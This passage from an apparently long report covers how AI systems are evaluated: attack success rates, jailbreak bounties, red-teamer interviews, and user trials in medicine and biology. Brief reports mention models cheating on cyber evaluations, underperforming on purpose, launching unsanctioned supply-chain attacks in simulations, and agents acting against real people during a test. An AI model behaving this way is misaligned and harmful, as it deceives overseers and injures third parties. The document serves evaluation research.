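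Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall. The results from the second simulated attack make real improvement more likely. For some decisions, though, the exact rate matters less than the fact that it isn't zero. An attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

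Someone who used the same model to draft emails would almost never see any of this. AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to a network, which ordinary users don't do. AISI also allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A 5,000-token conversation uses one twenty-thousandth of that. A company could read millions of chats about recipes and spreadsheets without learning that the model could take over a small network.

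Even expert testers can underestimate a model's abilities if they give it too few tokens. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Even so, the tests are nearly too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimated would take a human expert at least eight hours. On the simulated network attack, performance was still rising when the model reached the 100-million-token limit.

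Other features of the simulated network make it easier to attack than a real target. Nobody was defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The attack also started with the intruder already inside the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

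In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model solved a task before they credit it with the skill. Tests can also underestimate a model's skill. According to AISI, some models can deliberately underperform when told to, although as of December 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted.

Another reason to use experts in biology is that only someone who knows the subject can tell whether a dangerous answer is right. AISI scored laboratory protocols written by models for feasibility, then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored between 38% and 48% on AISI's open-ended questions, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher. These results show what models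 know, but the trial with novices described earlier found no clear gain in the laboratory.

Experts can also find behaviour that nobody asked the model for. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people then install. An ordinary user asking a chatbot for advice gives it no chance to do this, so the failure appears only when testers give the model tools and a realistic task.

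Capability tests can cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Such tests are risky because they give agents the access needed to make the results informative. In October, AISI described changes it had made to secure its testing environment.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

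People often use attack success rates to rank systems, but in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers at Microsoft argue that the evidence often doesn't support such rankings. They compare the problem to a medical trial that sets a new drug's two-year survival rate against the old drug's three-year rate. Both numbers could be accurate, but the comparison would be meaningless.

An attack success rate has a definite meaning only if the tester specifies what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test covers and in what proportions, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The rate then estimates a particular quantity, and two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate. The measurements also have to be valid. Researchers give the deliberately silly example of defining an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A tester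 could measure that rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

The number of tries is an easy detail to overlook. An attacker can send the same prompt many times and keep the worst reply. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The invented systems in this table show how much this can change a ranking.

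| System | How often the prompts work | Success rate with one try | Success rate within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every prompt works 10% of the time | 10% | 99.5% |
| B | One prompt in ten always works, the others never do | 10% | 10% |
| C | Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 39.5% |

On a single try, A and B look equally vulnerable, and C looks ten times safer than either. After 50 tries, C looks about four times worse than B. If one company publishes the one-try rate for A and another publishes the 50-try rate for C, C will appear weaker than A, although each attempt on C is ten times less likely to work.

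Results also depend on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. When the Microsoft researchers ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the average success rate for a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but how success was spread across the prompts changed greatly. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model at different temperatures, report the same single-try rate and get quite different rates when they allow repeated tries.

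In Anthropic's own tests, the measured success rate depended heavily on the choice of attacks. In a sample of messages from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with its ordinary safety training and no classifiers. In the later test, computer-generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a newer Claude model without classifiers. The questions, the attacks and the bar for success all differed, so these results don't show that the earlier model was six times safer. Even against a model with no safety training, the bounty messages succeeded only about 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much that the replies no longer matched what the grader expected.

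Even within the programme, results depended heavily on the question. At the looser standard, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest one, the programme might have announced a universal jailbreak.

Attack success rates become useful when only the safeguard changes. Sharma and colleagues ran the same sample of bounty messages through several versions of the system. The success rate fell from about 14% without classifiers to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both. This is fair evidence that the classifiers block attacks of that kind, but weaker evidence of how the system would fare against people who know about the new defence, because recorded attacks can't be adapted to it. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about their improved classifiers,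 which the bounty hunters never got to attack directly.

### What attackers' results depend on

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but not that it is common, even when the attack reveals an alarming ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

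Sceptics are right that a model's ability to attack a network doesn't show how many criminals will use it that way. But a lack of reported attacks after launch is weak evidence that the ability is harmless. Safeguards and monitoring may have stopped some attackers, others may not have learned to use the model yet, and victims don't always know how an intruder got in. A developer who relied on ordinary use to reveal the danger would not learn of it until the first serious attack.

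An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the result depends on who tried and for how long. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its programme became active. The bounty also stopped rewarding extra detail once an answer reached half the unprotected model's score, so participants had little reason to improve an attack beyond that point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. A report that nobody broke in should therefore state how many people tried, how experienced they were, what they knew about the system and what they stood to gain.

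Automated attackers are taking over some of this work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a complement to human red-teamers, because programs can try far more prompts and adapt them to a particular model's weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so these systems may now be easier to break than the hours its human experts needed in 2025 suggest.

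Human and automated testers look mainly for what their instructions tell them to find. Anthropic discarded nine reports from the bounty programme because they did not attack the right subject. That was reasonable for a test of weapons safeguards, but a participant who noticed that Claude was too quick to flatter a lonely user, or gave poor advice about a marriage, would have earned nothing for reporting it.

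## Interviews with red-teamers, and studies that recruit affected people as testers

Red-teamers mostly find what they are told to look for, so it matters who writes their instructions and why everyday harms seldom appear in them. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked such questions of 17 people in China who test generative AI systems or work closely with testers. The researchers used two early interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Some interviewees worked at technology companies, and others were contractors, university researchers or advisers on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

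### Why company testers seldom look for everyday harms

Red teaming usually starts late. Eleven interviewees said it starts after engineers have built the software, and four said it starts just before the public release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the blue team, the engineers defending the system, should win. Another contractor's team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. Both cases involved technical break-ins, which most companies hire red teams to find. Managers would probably be even less receptive to a vaguer finding, such as that a chatbot might be bad for lonely people.

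Other testers worked from lists. One had to check that a social media platform's comment-writing bot avoided certain keywords, and his four-person team divided the list. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would produce them. Ren and colleagues think that firms often test this way to meet the regulator's minimum requirements. An engineer at an e-commerce company told them that her firm would aim to be the second least compliant in the industry. Keyword checks miss harmful replies that contain no forbidden word, including most replies that slowly make someone dependent on a chatbot.

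Few interviewees used research on real users to decide what counts as harm. One company recruited users for its red team, but it picked aggressive ones and assigned them to cause disruption. A university researcher said he tried to take the user's perspective himself. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, interviewees gave vague answers, such as teenagers whose psychological state might suffer.

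Bringing in subject experts did not always solve the problem. An engineer on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised his team and that their standard questionnaires were sound. But people were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot gave them the questionnaires, and long ones made some users anxious, so the team shortened them. The psychologists understood mental illness but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot.

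Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stay invisible until after deployment. Their interviews show clearly how a team could miss such a risk, but are weaker evidence that teams do. The interviewees mostly described tests that someone had restricted or cut short, and did not describe specific harms that testers had overlooked and users later suffered.

### What dataset builders leave out

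Many automated tests rely on published collections of attack prompts, and the people who build these collections decide which harms a developer will look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such collections. Nineteen studied only single prompts and their replies, and three studied longer conversations. All had a background in computer science. None reported working on red teaming with an expert from another field, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Another said that only professionals could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

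Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, with the goal of finding many different ones that work. Single prompts suit this approach because a program can generate and score them in bulk. Researchers also reuse well-known datasets to compare their results with earlier papers, and so adopt the lists of harms those datasets cover. One researcher had used BeaverTails, a set of questions sorted into 14 categories of harm, and found that most of its 100 or more harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another filled his dataset mainly with requests for illegal advice, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. A dataset can omit tests for flattery or loneliness without anyone having decided to exclude them.

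Some interviewees had noticed harm in ordinary exchanges. One described how a model answered a question about whether long phone use affects eyesight, which an attacker would have no reason to ask. In English, the model warned that phone use would inevitably ruin the person's vision and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the person to keep using the phone freely.

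The figure of 19 out of 22 is weak evidence about the big AI companies, however. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people who had published or worked with public datasets, first inviting those whose work was most downloaded and cited. Fifteen of those who accepted were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. Company red teams sometimes hold long conversations, as Microsoft's did when its testers played a user with depressive thoughts. Practice may also have changed since the interviews. One interviewee said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from the launch of ChatGPT, which would date his interview to around 2024.

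### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews can help explain why people work as they do, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people work that way. Neither group of interviewees was a random sample. Ren and colleagues recruited through social media and then asked participants to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who know each other and have similar experiences. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk. Ren and colleagues heard mainly the red teams' side of their disputes with managers.

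Self-reports can be unreliable because people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to limit this by reading participants' published work before the interviews and asking about specific datasets. Watching red-teamers at work would help verify their accounts, but most companies keep that work confidential.

The Chinese setting matters too, because government agencies helped to compile the list of sensitive terms, and a tester at an American company would face different constraints. Still, the study of testers in China and the study of dataset builders in eight countries both found that testers seldom had a clear idea of which users were at risk. That agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. It might be stronger still if the researchers had come from different fields, but both teams study how people interact with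 computers, and both recommend more of their own field's methods as the remedy.

### Red-teamers' working conditions

Testers with little standing in a company are in a weak position to press an unwelcome finding. On one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern would need some courage to tell a senior engineer that a finished product might harm some users, especially if the harm were hard to demonstrate.

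The work can also be distressing. Testers often have to read or label violent and pornographic material, and most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that after men testing AI-generated pornography complained that it affected their health or private lives, her managers gradually moved the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to resign. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that managers may assign red-teaming work according to who will tolerate it.

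Academic red-teamers can also lose access to the models they test. OpenAI cut off one lab's access because the lab's red-teaming study had generated harmful content, which violated the company's terms of use.

### Testers recruited for their own experience

In participatory red teaming, people affected by a harm try to make an AI system produce it. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many employers and others in the country consider graduates of these universities less able. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this stereotype, with the help of prompt templates.

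The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Some of what they objected to would be easy for an outsider to miss. They often marked a reply as harmful because it presented discrimination as a fact of life or advised them to overcome it through their own efforts. However, many of the prompts told the model to play a prejudiced person, which a student who wanted careers advice would not do. The results therefore show what the chatbots will say when people try to provoke harmful replies, but not how often they would say it to such a student.

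The success rate also depends on the participants' own judgement. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill, but it could equally mean that these participants classify more replies as harmful.

Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100, and it was higher after the session than before it, by an average of about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, roughly 17 people in 20 finished more distressed than they started. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities. Their view of their own group seemed to worsen too, but that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). A standard correction for the six main measures Kim and colleagues tested would require a p-value below about 0.008.

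Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One reported a pounding heartbeat, and two felt that their futures might not turn out well. But 14 participants found the session too short, and most wanted to take part again. The study had no control group, so the distress may have come from reading offensive material in general rather than attacks on their own group, and nobody checked how long it lasted. Participants received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers a similar rate for work that did not require them to seek out insults about themselves.

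The website WeAudit puts users under less strain by asking them to compare pictures. In the main study in *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at a US university used it to look for bias in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The students worked alone for 40 minutes and could then use a discussion forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, about three quarters of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing them next to the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

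Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then reviewed the reports. Several appreciated users' explanations of why a picture was harmful and to whom. One said the checkbox for harms that concerned users personally would help the team decide which reports to give more weight. Some also valued forum comments in which other students expressed surprise, because these helped show which faults to fix first. One explained that surprise showed how people might react if someone posted the picture on Twitter and the press took it up. Deng and colleagues are uneasy about using surprise this way, because it puts the company's reputation ahead of the people the picture harms.

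Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret, and some reviewers wanted users to rate how severe each harm was. The reports did not concern the reviewers' own products, and the reviewers only imagined how they might use them, so the study cannot show that user reports lead to repairs. During the three weeks of discussion, 17 of the students posted 62 comments, which is little evidence about whether people would keep testing in their own time.

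Companies and conference organisers had already opened such tests to much larger crowds. In 2021, Twitter invited the public to find harmful biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI later ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT users. The volunteers at the 2023 DEF CON exercise were far more varied than any company's staff, but they came to a hacking conference to attack chatbots, so they had a red-teamer's intent even when they lacked the skill. Large events also produce more material than people can review by hand. One organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a red-teaming competition had collected more than two million chats.

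### Do affected people find what experts miss?

A proper test of this claim would give both groups the same system, instructions and amount of time, then compare what they found. None of the four studies does this. Participants in the Korean study were sure that their experience helped, and one said that an outsider "can't ask deeper questions", but this was a guess, since no outsiders took part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for studies that compare insiders with outsiders directly.

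Deng and colleagues say that their students surfaced "previously undetected biases and harms", but they did not have experts do the same 40-minute task for comparison. Their examples concern faults that the students themselves had at first overlooked. The students also had expert help, because the website offered examples from earlier professional audits. Students who looked at more examples reported harms at a higher rate and often submitted close variations on what they had seen. One student reported a bias in "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots straight after reading about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles. Race and gender, which professional auditors already examine, made up 69% of the tags students used for affected groups.

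Earlier research that these authors cite comes closer to a test. In one study, members of a stereotyped group gave the same conversations higher harm ratings than outsiders did. The study compared how people judge conversations, not what they find when they go looking for failures. The result still matters for testing, because a red-teamer who sees nothing wrong with a reply will not report it. Higher ratings do not prove that group members are more accurate, but their reaction is important evidence when they are the people the reply would hurt.

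Other examples are harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues cite work in which disabled people found that AI images showed people like them mainly as sad, lonely wheelchair users. They don't mention any experts who examined the same images and missed this. Kim and colleagues cite medical professionals who found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. That supports recruiting people with subject knowledge, but medical professionals are experts of another kind, not the patients whom the failures would harm.

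The evidence is therefore fair that affected people judge replies differently, and much weaker that they discover different failures.

### A wider brief for red teams

Perhaps the same testers should be kept and given a wider brief. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want red-teamers to build scenarios around particular groups, such as children or older adults, define the harms with help from experts in the field, and judge whole conversations instead of single replies. Much of what the interviewees described supports this, since a tester given only a keyword list can report little else. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English, so testers can find faults in longer conversations that they would miss with single prompts.

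Users also need good instructions. Before building their website, Deng and colleagues watched 11 members of the public test an image generator, and only one drew on personal experience without the researchers suggesting it. People in an affected group don't necessarily look for the harms that affect them.

However, whoever writes a brief has to know which harms to include. A red team in California is unlikely to think of prejudice against graduates of regional Korean universities. People from the affected group may therefore be most useful before testing starts, when they can say which harms to look for. Limiting their role to this stage would also spare them the distress of provoking insults about themselves, but the testers might then miss replies that only the affected group would recognise as harmful.

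A wider brief also leaves the same testers less time for each topic. The outside specialists who tested GPT-4 spent between 500 and 2,000 hours on it in total. If a developer spent all of that time covering 20 groups of users in 10 kinds of conversation, each of the 200 combinations would get between 2.5 and 10 hours. Widening the brief without adding hours would make a developer less likely to discover a jailbreak like the one that took AISI's experts more than seven hours.

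A wider brief would not make managers act on the results either. The testers who broke into the weather system were following their brief, but their managers still stopped them. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier, when changes cost less, and involving members of the public, who are often freer than employees to speak up. Both ideas make sense, but the interviews do not show whether companies that adopt them fix more faults.

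The short length of tests is a further limit, whoever carries them out. Kim and colleagues' participants attacked a chatbot for 45 minutes, and the WeAudit students tested for 40. Both groups were deliberately looking for faults, whereas someone who has come to rely on a chatbot over several months is not, and may not think that anything has gone wrong.

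## Controlled comparisons: the same kind of system, different people

Researchers can find out how much the person matters by keeping the AI system the same and changing who uses it or how they use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods, tried this in a pilot study called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications, each of which handled one or more of three tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

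### One application, three kinds of test

NIST tested every application in three ways. In model testing, an engineer sent it scripted prompts. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, for instance by revealing a plot twist. Field testers chose their own series, diet or destination and chatted with it until they had what they needed.

The tasks are deliberately harmless. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses keeping a plot twist from a viewer as a stand-in for keeping dangerous biological information from an attacker. This lets NIST study how safeguards fail without handling anything dangerous, although few people will try as hard to learn a plot twist as they would to obtain a weapon.

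Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. For three of the applications, *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) converted each label and answer to a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For each kind of test, it combined the scores within each question and then across questions, which gave one score for the annotators and one for the testers, and averaged the two. In field testing of the meal planner, for example, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the testers' was 2.03, which average 2.80. An application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores, so the meal planner's is 6.30, although the average of the three is 4.16.

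| Source of the score | Meal planner | TV series | Trip planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 6.30 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.52 |
| Red teaming, testers' own answers | 3.05 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| Red teaming, average | 3.39 | 3.55 | 2.88 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.06 |
| Field testing, testers' own answers | 2.03 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
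| Field testing, average | 2.80 | 4.29 | 2.36 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the columns, because each describes a different application doing a different task.

The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the application may cope badly with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. Missed faults can't explain much of the gap, because annotators also read the field testers' conversations and gave them much lower (better) scores. For basic functionality, they gave the meal planner 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. The prompts are a more likely cause. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for the meat "the more raw, the better".

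The TV application shows the opposite pattern. Field testing produced a higher risk score than red teaming, and the testers themselves seemed to see more risk than the annotators did. But the testers' 5.00 is the median of their scores on five questions. They gave the application 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate, and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. A score of 5.00 corresponds to the midpoint of a seven-point questionnaire scale, so the typical tester found the answers mediocre and noticed no spoilers.

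The mean of the same five scores is 3.33. If Greenberg and colleagues had used the mean, the testers would have seen slightly less risk than the annotators, and the field testing score would have been about 3.46, just below the red teaming score. Both striking results for the TV application therefore depend on the median, which the researchers used only in field testing.

The individual questions are more informative than the totals. Annotators scored the red-teamers' conversations worse on whether the application had broken its own rules, for all three applications: 5.40 against 3.26 for the TV series, 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner, and 3.87 against 3.42 for the trip planner. Out-of-date information was worse in the field testers' conversations for the TV series and the meal planner. This would be expected if attackers are better at provoking forbidden replies, while people with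 a practical purpose more often get replies that are simply unhelpful.

The annotators found rule violations in field testers' conversations about television, but the typical tester reported no spoilers. This may be partly because NIST also counts it as a violation when an application withholds harmless information, and partly because people who haven't watched the later episodes can't recognise a spoiler. Users' reports are weak evidence about faults they lack the knowledge to notice.

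All these differences could be partly noise. The three examples draw on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 sessions, and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet worked out how to put margins of error on the scores. They therefore present the scores as descriptions of single applications, not as rankings. NIST also decided which questions would count towards the score after testing ended. In 111 of 964 judgements about rule-breaking, annotators could not tell whether a violation had occurred.

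For superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 each in red teaming. Three unrelated chatbots are unlikely to match so closely, so these scores probably reflect how NIST collected or pooled the labels. Without them, the annotators' field-testing score for the meal planner falls from 3.56 to 2.92, which is still above the testers' own 2.03.

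NIST is continuing with the method and published a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026. The pilot plan excluded long-term use by requiring applications to start afresh each session, though they could adapt to a user within a session.

### Medical advice with and without a person in between

Misjudging a chatbot's answer is more dangerous when the question is medical, because the user could die. Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial of language models for medical decisions by the public, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Nearly 1,300 people recruited online had to name the likely condition and decide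 what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to an emergency department.

The researchers assigned some participants at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine. They also gave the scenarios straight to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports these results:

| Who handled the scenario | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
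|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 56% |
| Person using a model | under 35% | about 44% |

People who used search tools named the condition more than 40% of the time, and Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, considers their lead over the chatbot users statistically meaningful. Participants with chatbots were no better at choosing an action than those without.

The gap in naming the condition is about 60 percentage points. Someone who had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the model's answer should have scored close to 95%. Participants tended to give information in pieces and often didn't know which details the model needed. The models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis.

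Small differences in wording also mattered. Two volunteers described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model advised them to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine, which could have been fatal. Mahdi says nobody knows why the wording had such an effect. However, only the first volunteer said that the pain came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

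An expert tester who typed in the full scenario would have correctly found that the models were excellent at diagnosis, but that finding would be a poor guide to what the public gets. The models' medical knowledge was so nearly complete that Mahdi thinks it would be difficult to improve, and he attributes the problem to their interaction with people.

The trial also differs from real life because participants described somebody else's symptoms from a written page. Real patients can answer follow-up questions the page doesn't cover and have much more reason to persist, but they may also be frightened or confused, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

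Trials with 1,300 people are slow, so developers would like a faster test that predicts their results. The standard tests that Bean and colleagues used for comparison involve no human users, and models that did well on them did badly with people. Testers can also act as patients. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared two versions of a model in a double-blind examination in which psychiatrists played the patients. The version trained in simulation did better. Automated testing on 127 scenarios ranked the two versions the same way, although the two methods did not always agree.

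That kind of agreement gives some confidence about which version to choose, but it doesn't show that either method would predict how the public fares. Psychiatrists know what a clinician needs to hear, which Bean's volunteers often didn't. Even so, when the psychiatric researchers made their cases adversarial, they found a failure much like the one with the headache. The model sometimes didn't ask the questions that would have uncovered a hidden crisis. A filter that screens replies for harmful text can't catch this failure, because the reply contains no harmful text.

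### Novices in a biology laboratory

A gap between what a model can explain and what people get from it is harmful in medicine, but in dangerous biology it would reduce risk, so developers need to know whether it exists there. Experts who probe a model can establish that it can correctly explain a laboratory procedure. To conclude that the model would help a beginner make a virus, a developer must also assume that the beginner could get that explanation from it and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues tested those assumptions directly in a trial with 153 novices.

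The researchers gave participants goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The people assessing their samples did not know who had used a model.

The success rates on the core tasks, 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, were well below what experts had expected. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted 27% and 12%. They correctly expected laboratory work to be difficult but underestimated how difficult it would be for beginners, and they expected models to more than double the success rate. A developer who relies only on experts' impressions of what a novice could do with a model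 is relying on the same kind of judgement.

Hong and colleagues suggest why experts might overestimate the benefit. Tests of biological knowledge use questions that experts wrote in technical language. An expert can ask a precise question and notice a wrong answer, but a beginner may not know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Participants with models thought less of them in the eighth week than in the second, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped.

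The trial still doesn't show that models are useless to beginners. About 69% of participants with models grew cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached that step.

The main result also did not rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

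A statistically insignificant result should change anyone's mind only a little. It has a 64% chance of occurring if models double the odds, and about a 95% chance if they have no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so someone who thought a doubling was as likely as no effect should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The actual counts, with slightly fewer successes among people who had models, are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, but both groups had too few successes to settle the matter.

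Even a precise estimate would describe only the average novice. A developer who worries about weapons is more concerned with the most capable and determined beginner among thousands, who might not be among the 77 who got models. An attacker could also practise with a model for more than four hours before starting, and could study at home, which the trial's rules forbade. But the trial was easier in some ways, since participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified the DNA-cloning task.

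Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28, and the test included no models released after August 2025 and no specialised biology tools. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average beginner competent at the whole sequence of tasks in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a talented beginner could do with a current model, so developers still have to give weight to what expert testers find on that question.

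### Four weeks with a chatbot

The month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, linked heavier use of ChatGPT to loneliness. It also included a randomised experiment on the format and topic of conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format and topic. Participants typed to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, or spoke to a version with a neutral or more expressive voice. The topic was open, personal (for example, what the participant was most grateful for) or impersonal (for example, how history had shaped modern technology). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* lists the two questions the researchers registered in advance, both about format and topic.

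After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Those who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The effects were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored about 0.04 lower than those who typed. The advantages of voice disappeared among people who used the chatbot most.

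Adjusting for time spent makes these results less clear than those of a randomised trial would normally be. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Comparing people who spent equal time may therefore match an unusually keen typist with an average talker, and the two could differ in other ways. Comparing whole groups, regardless of time spent, would avoid this problem. It would also be more relevant in practice, since a company that makes its chatbot's voice more engaging will usually get longer conversations too.

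After the same adjustment, participants overall became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused either change.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment with a better comparison. Participants rated their loneliness before and after talking for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One was a companion, one was a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the third, the control, could help only with unit conversion, arithmetic and grammar. The paper's conclusion that companions reduce loneliness is compatible with the four-week result. A chat could cheer someone up for an evening and still, over a month, replace calls to friends, though neither study tests this.

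A trial could test this by assigning some people to use a chatbot freely and others to go without for several months. Researchers could hardly tell lonely people to talk to a chatbot for hours every night, so they would still have to compare those who chose to do so with similar people who had no access. The trial would also need to be very large to find a rare harm. If long use seriously harmed one person in a thousand, the study of 981 people would have included about one such person. It might also have missed the people most at risk, since its participants were 40 years old on average and more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot.

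### Adults posing as teenagers

Researchers seldom ask vulnerable children to test a chatbot, and often have adults pretend to be children instead. Clark's three fictional teenagers were one example. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, a much larger test of the ChatGPT mode of the same name, which OpenAI had introduced for users under 18 on 18 August. To find out what the new settings had changed for teenagers, the researchers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, before and after the launch, and asked child psychiatrists and a paediatrician to assess the replies. The group concluded that the product was an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

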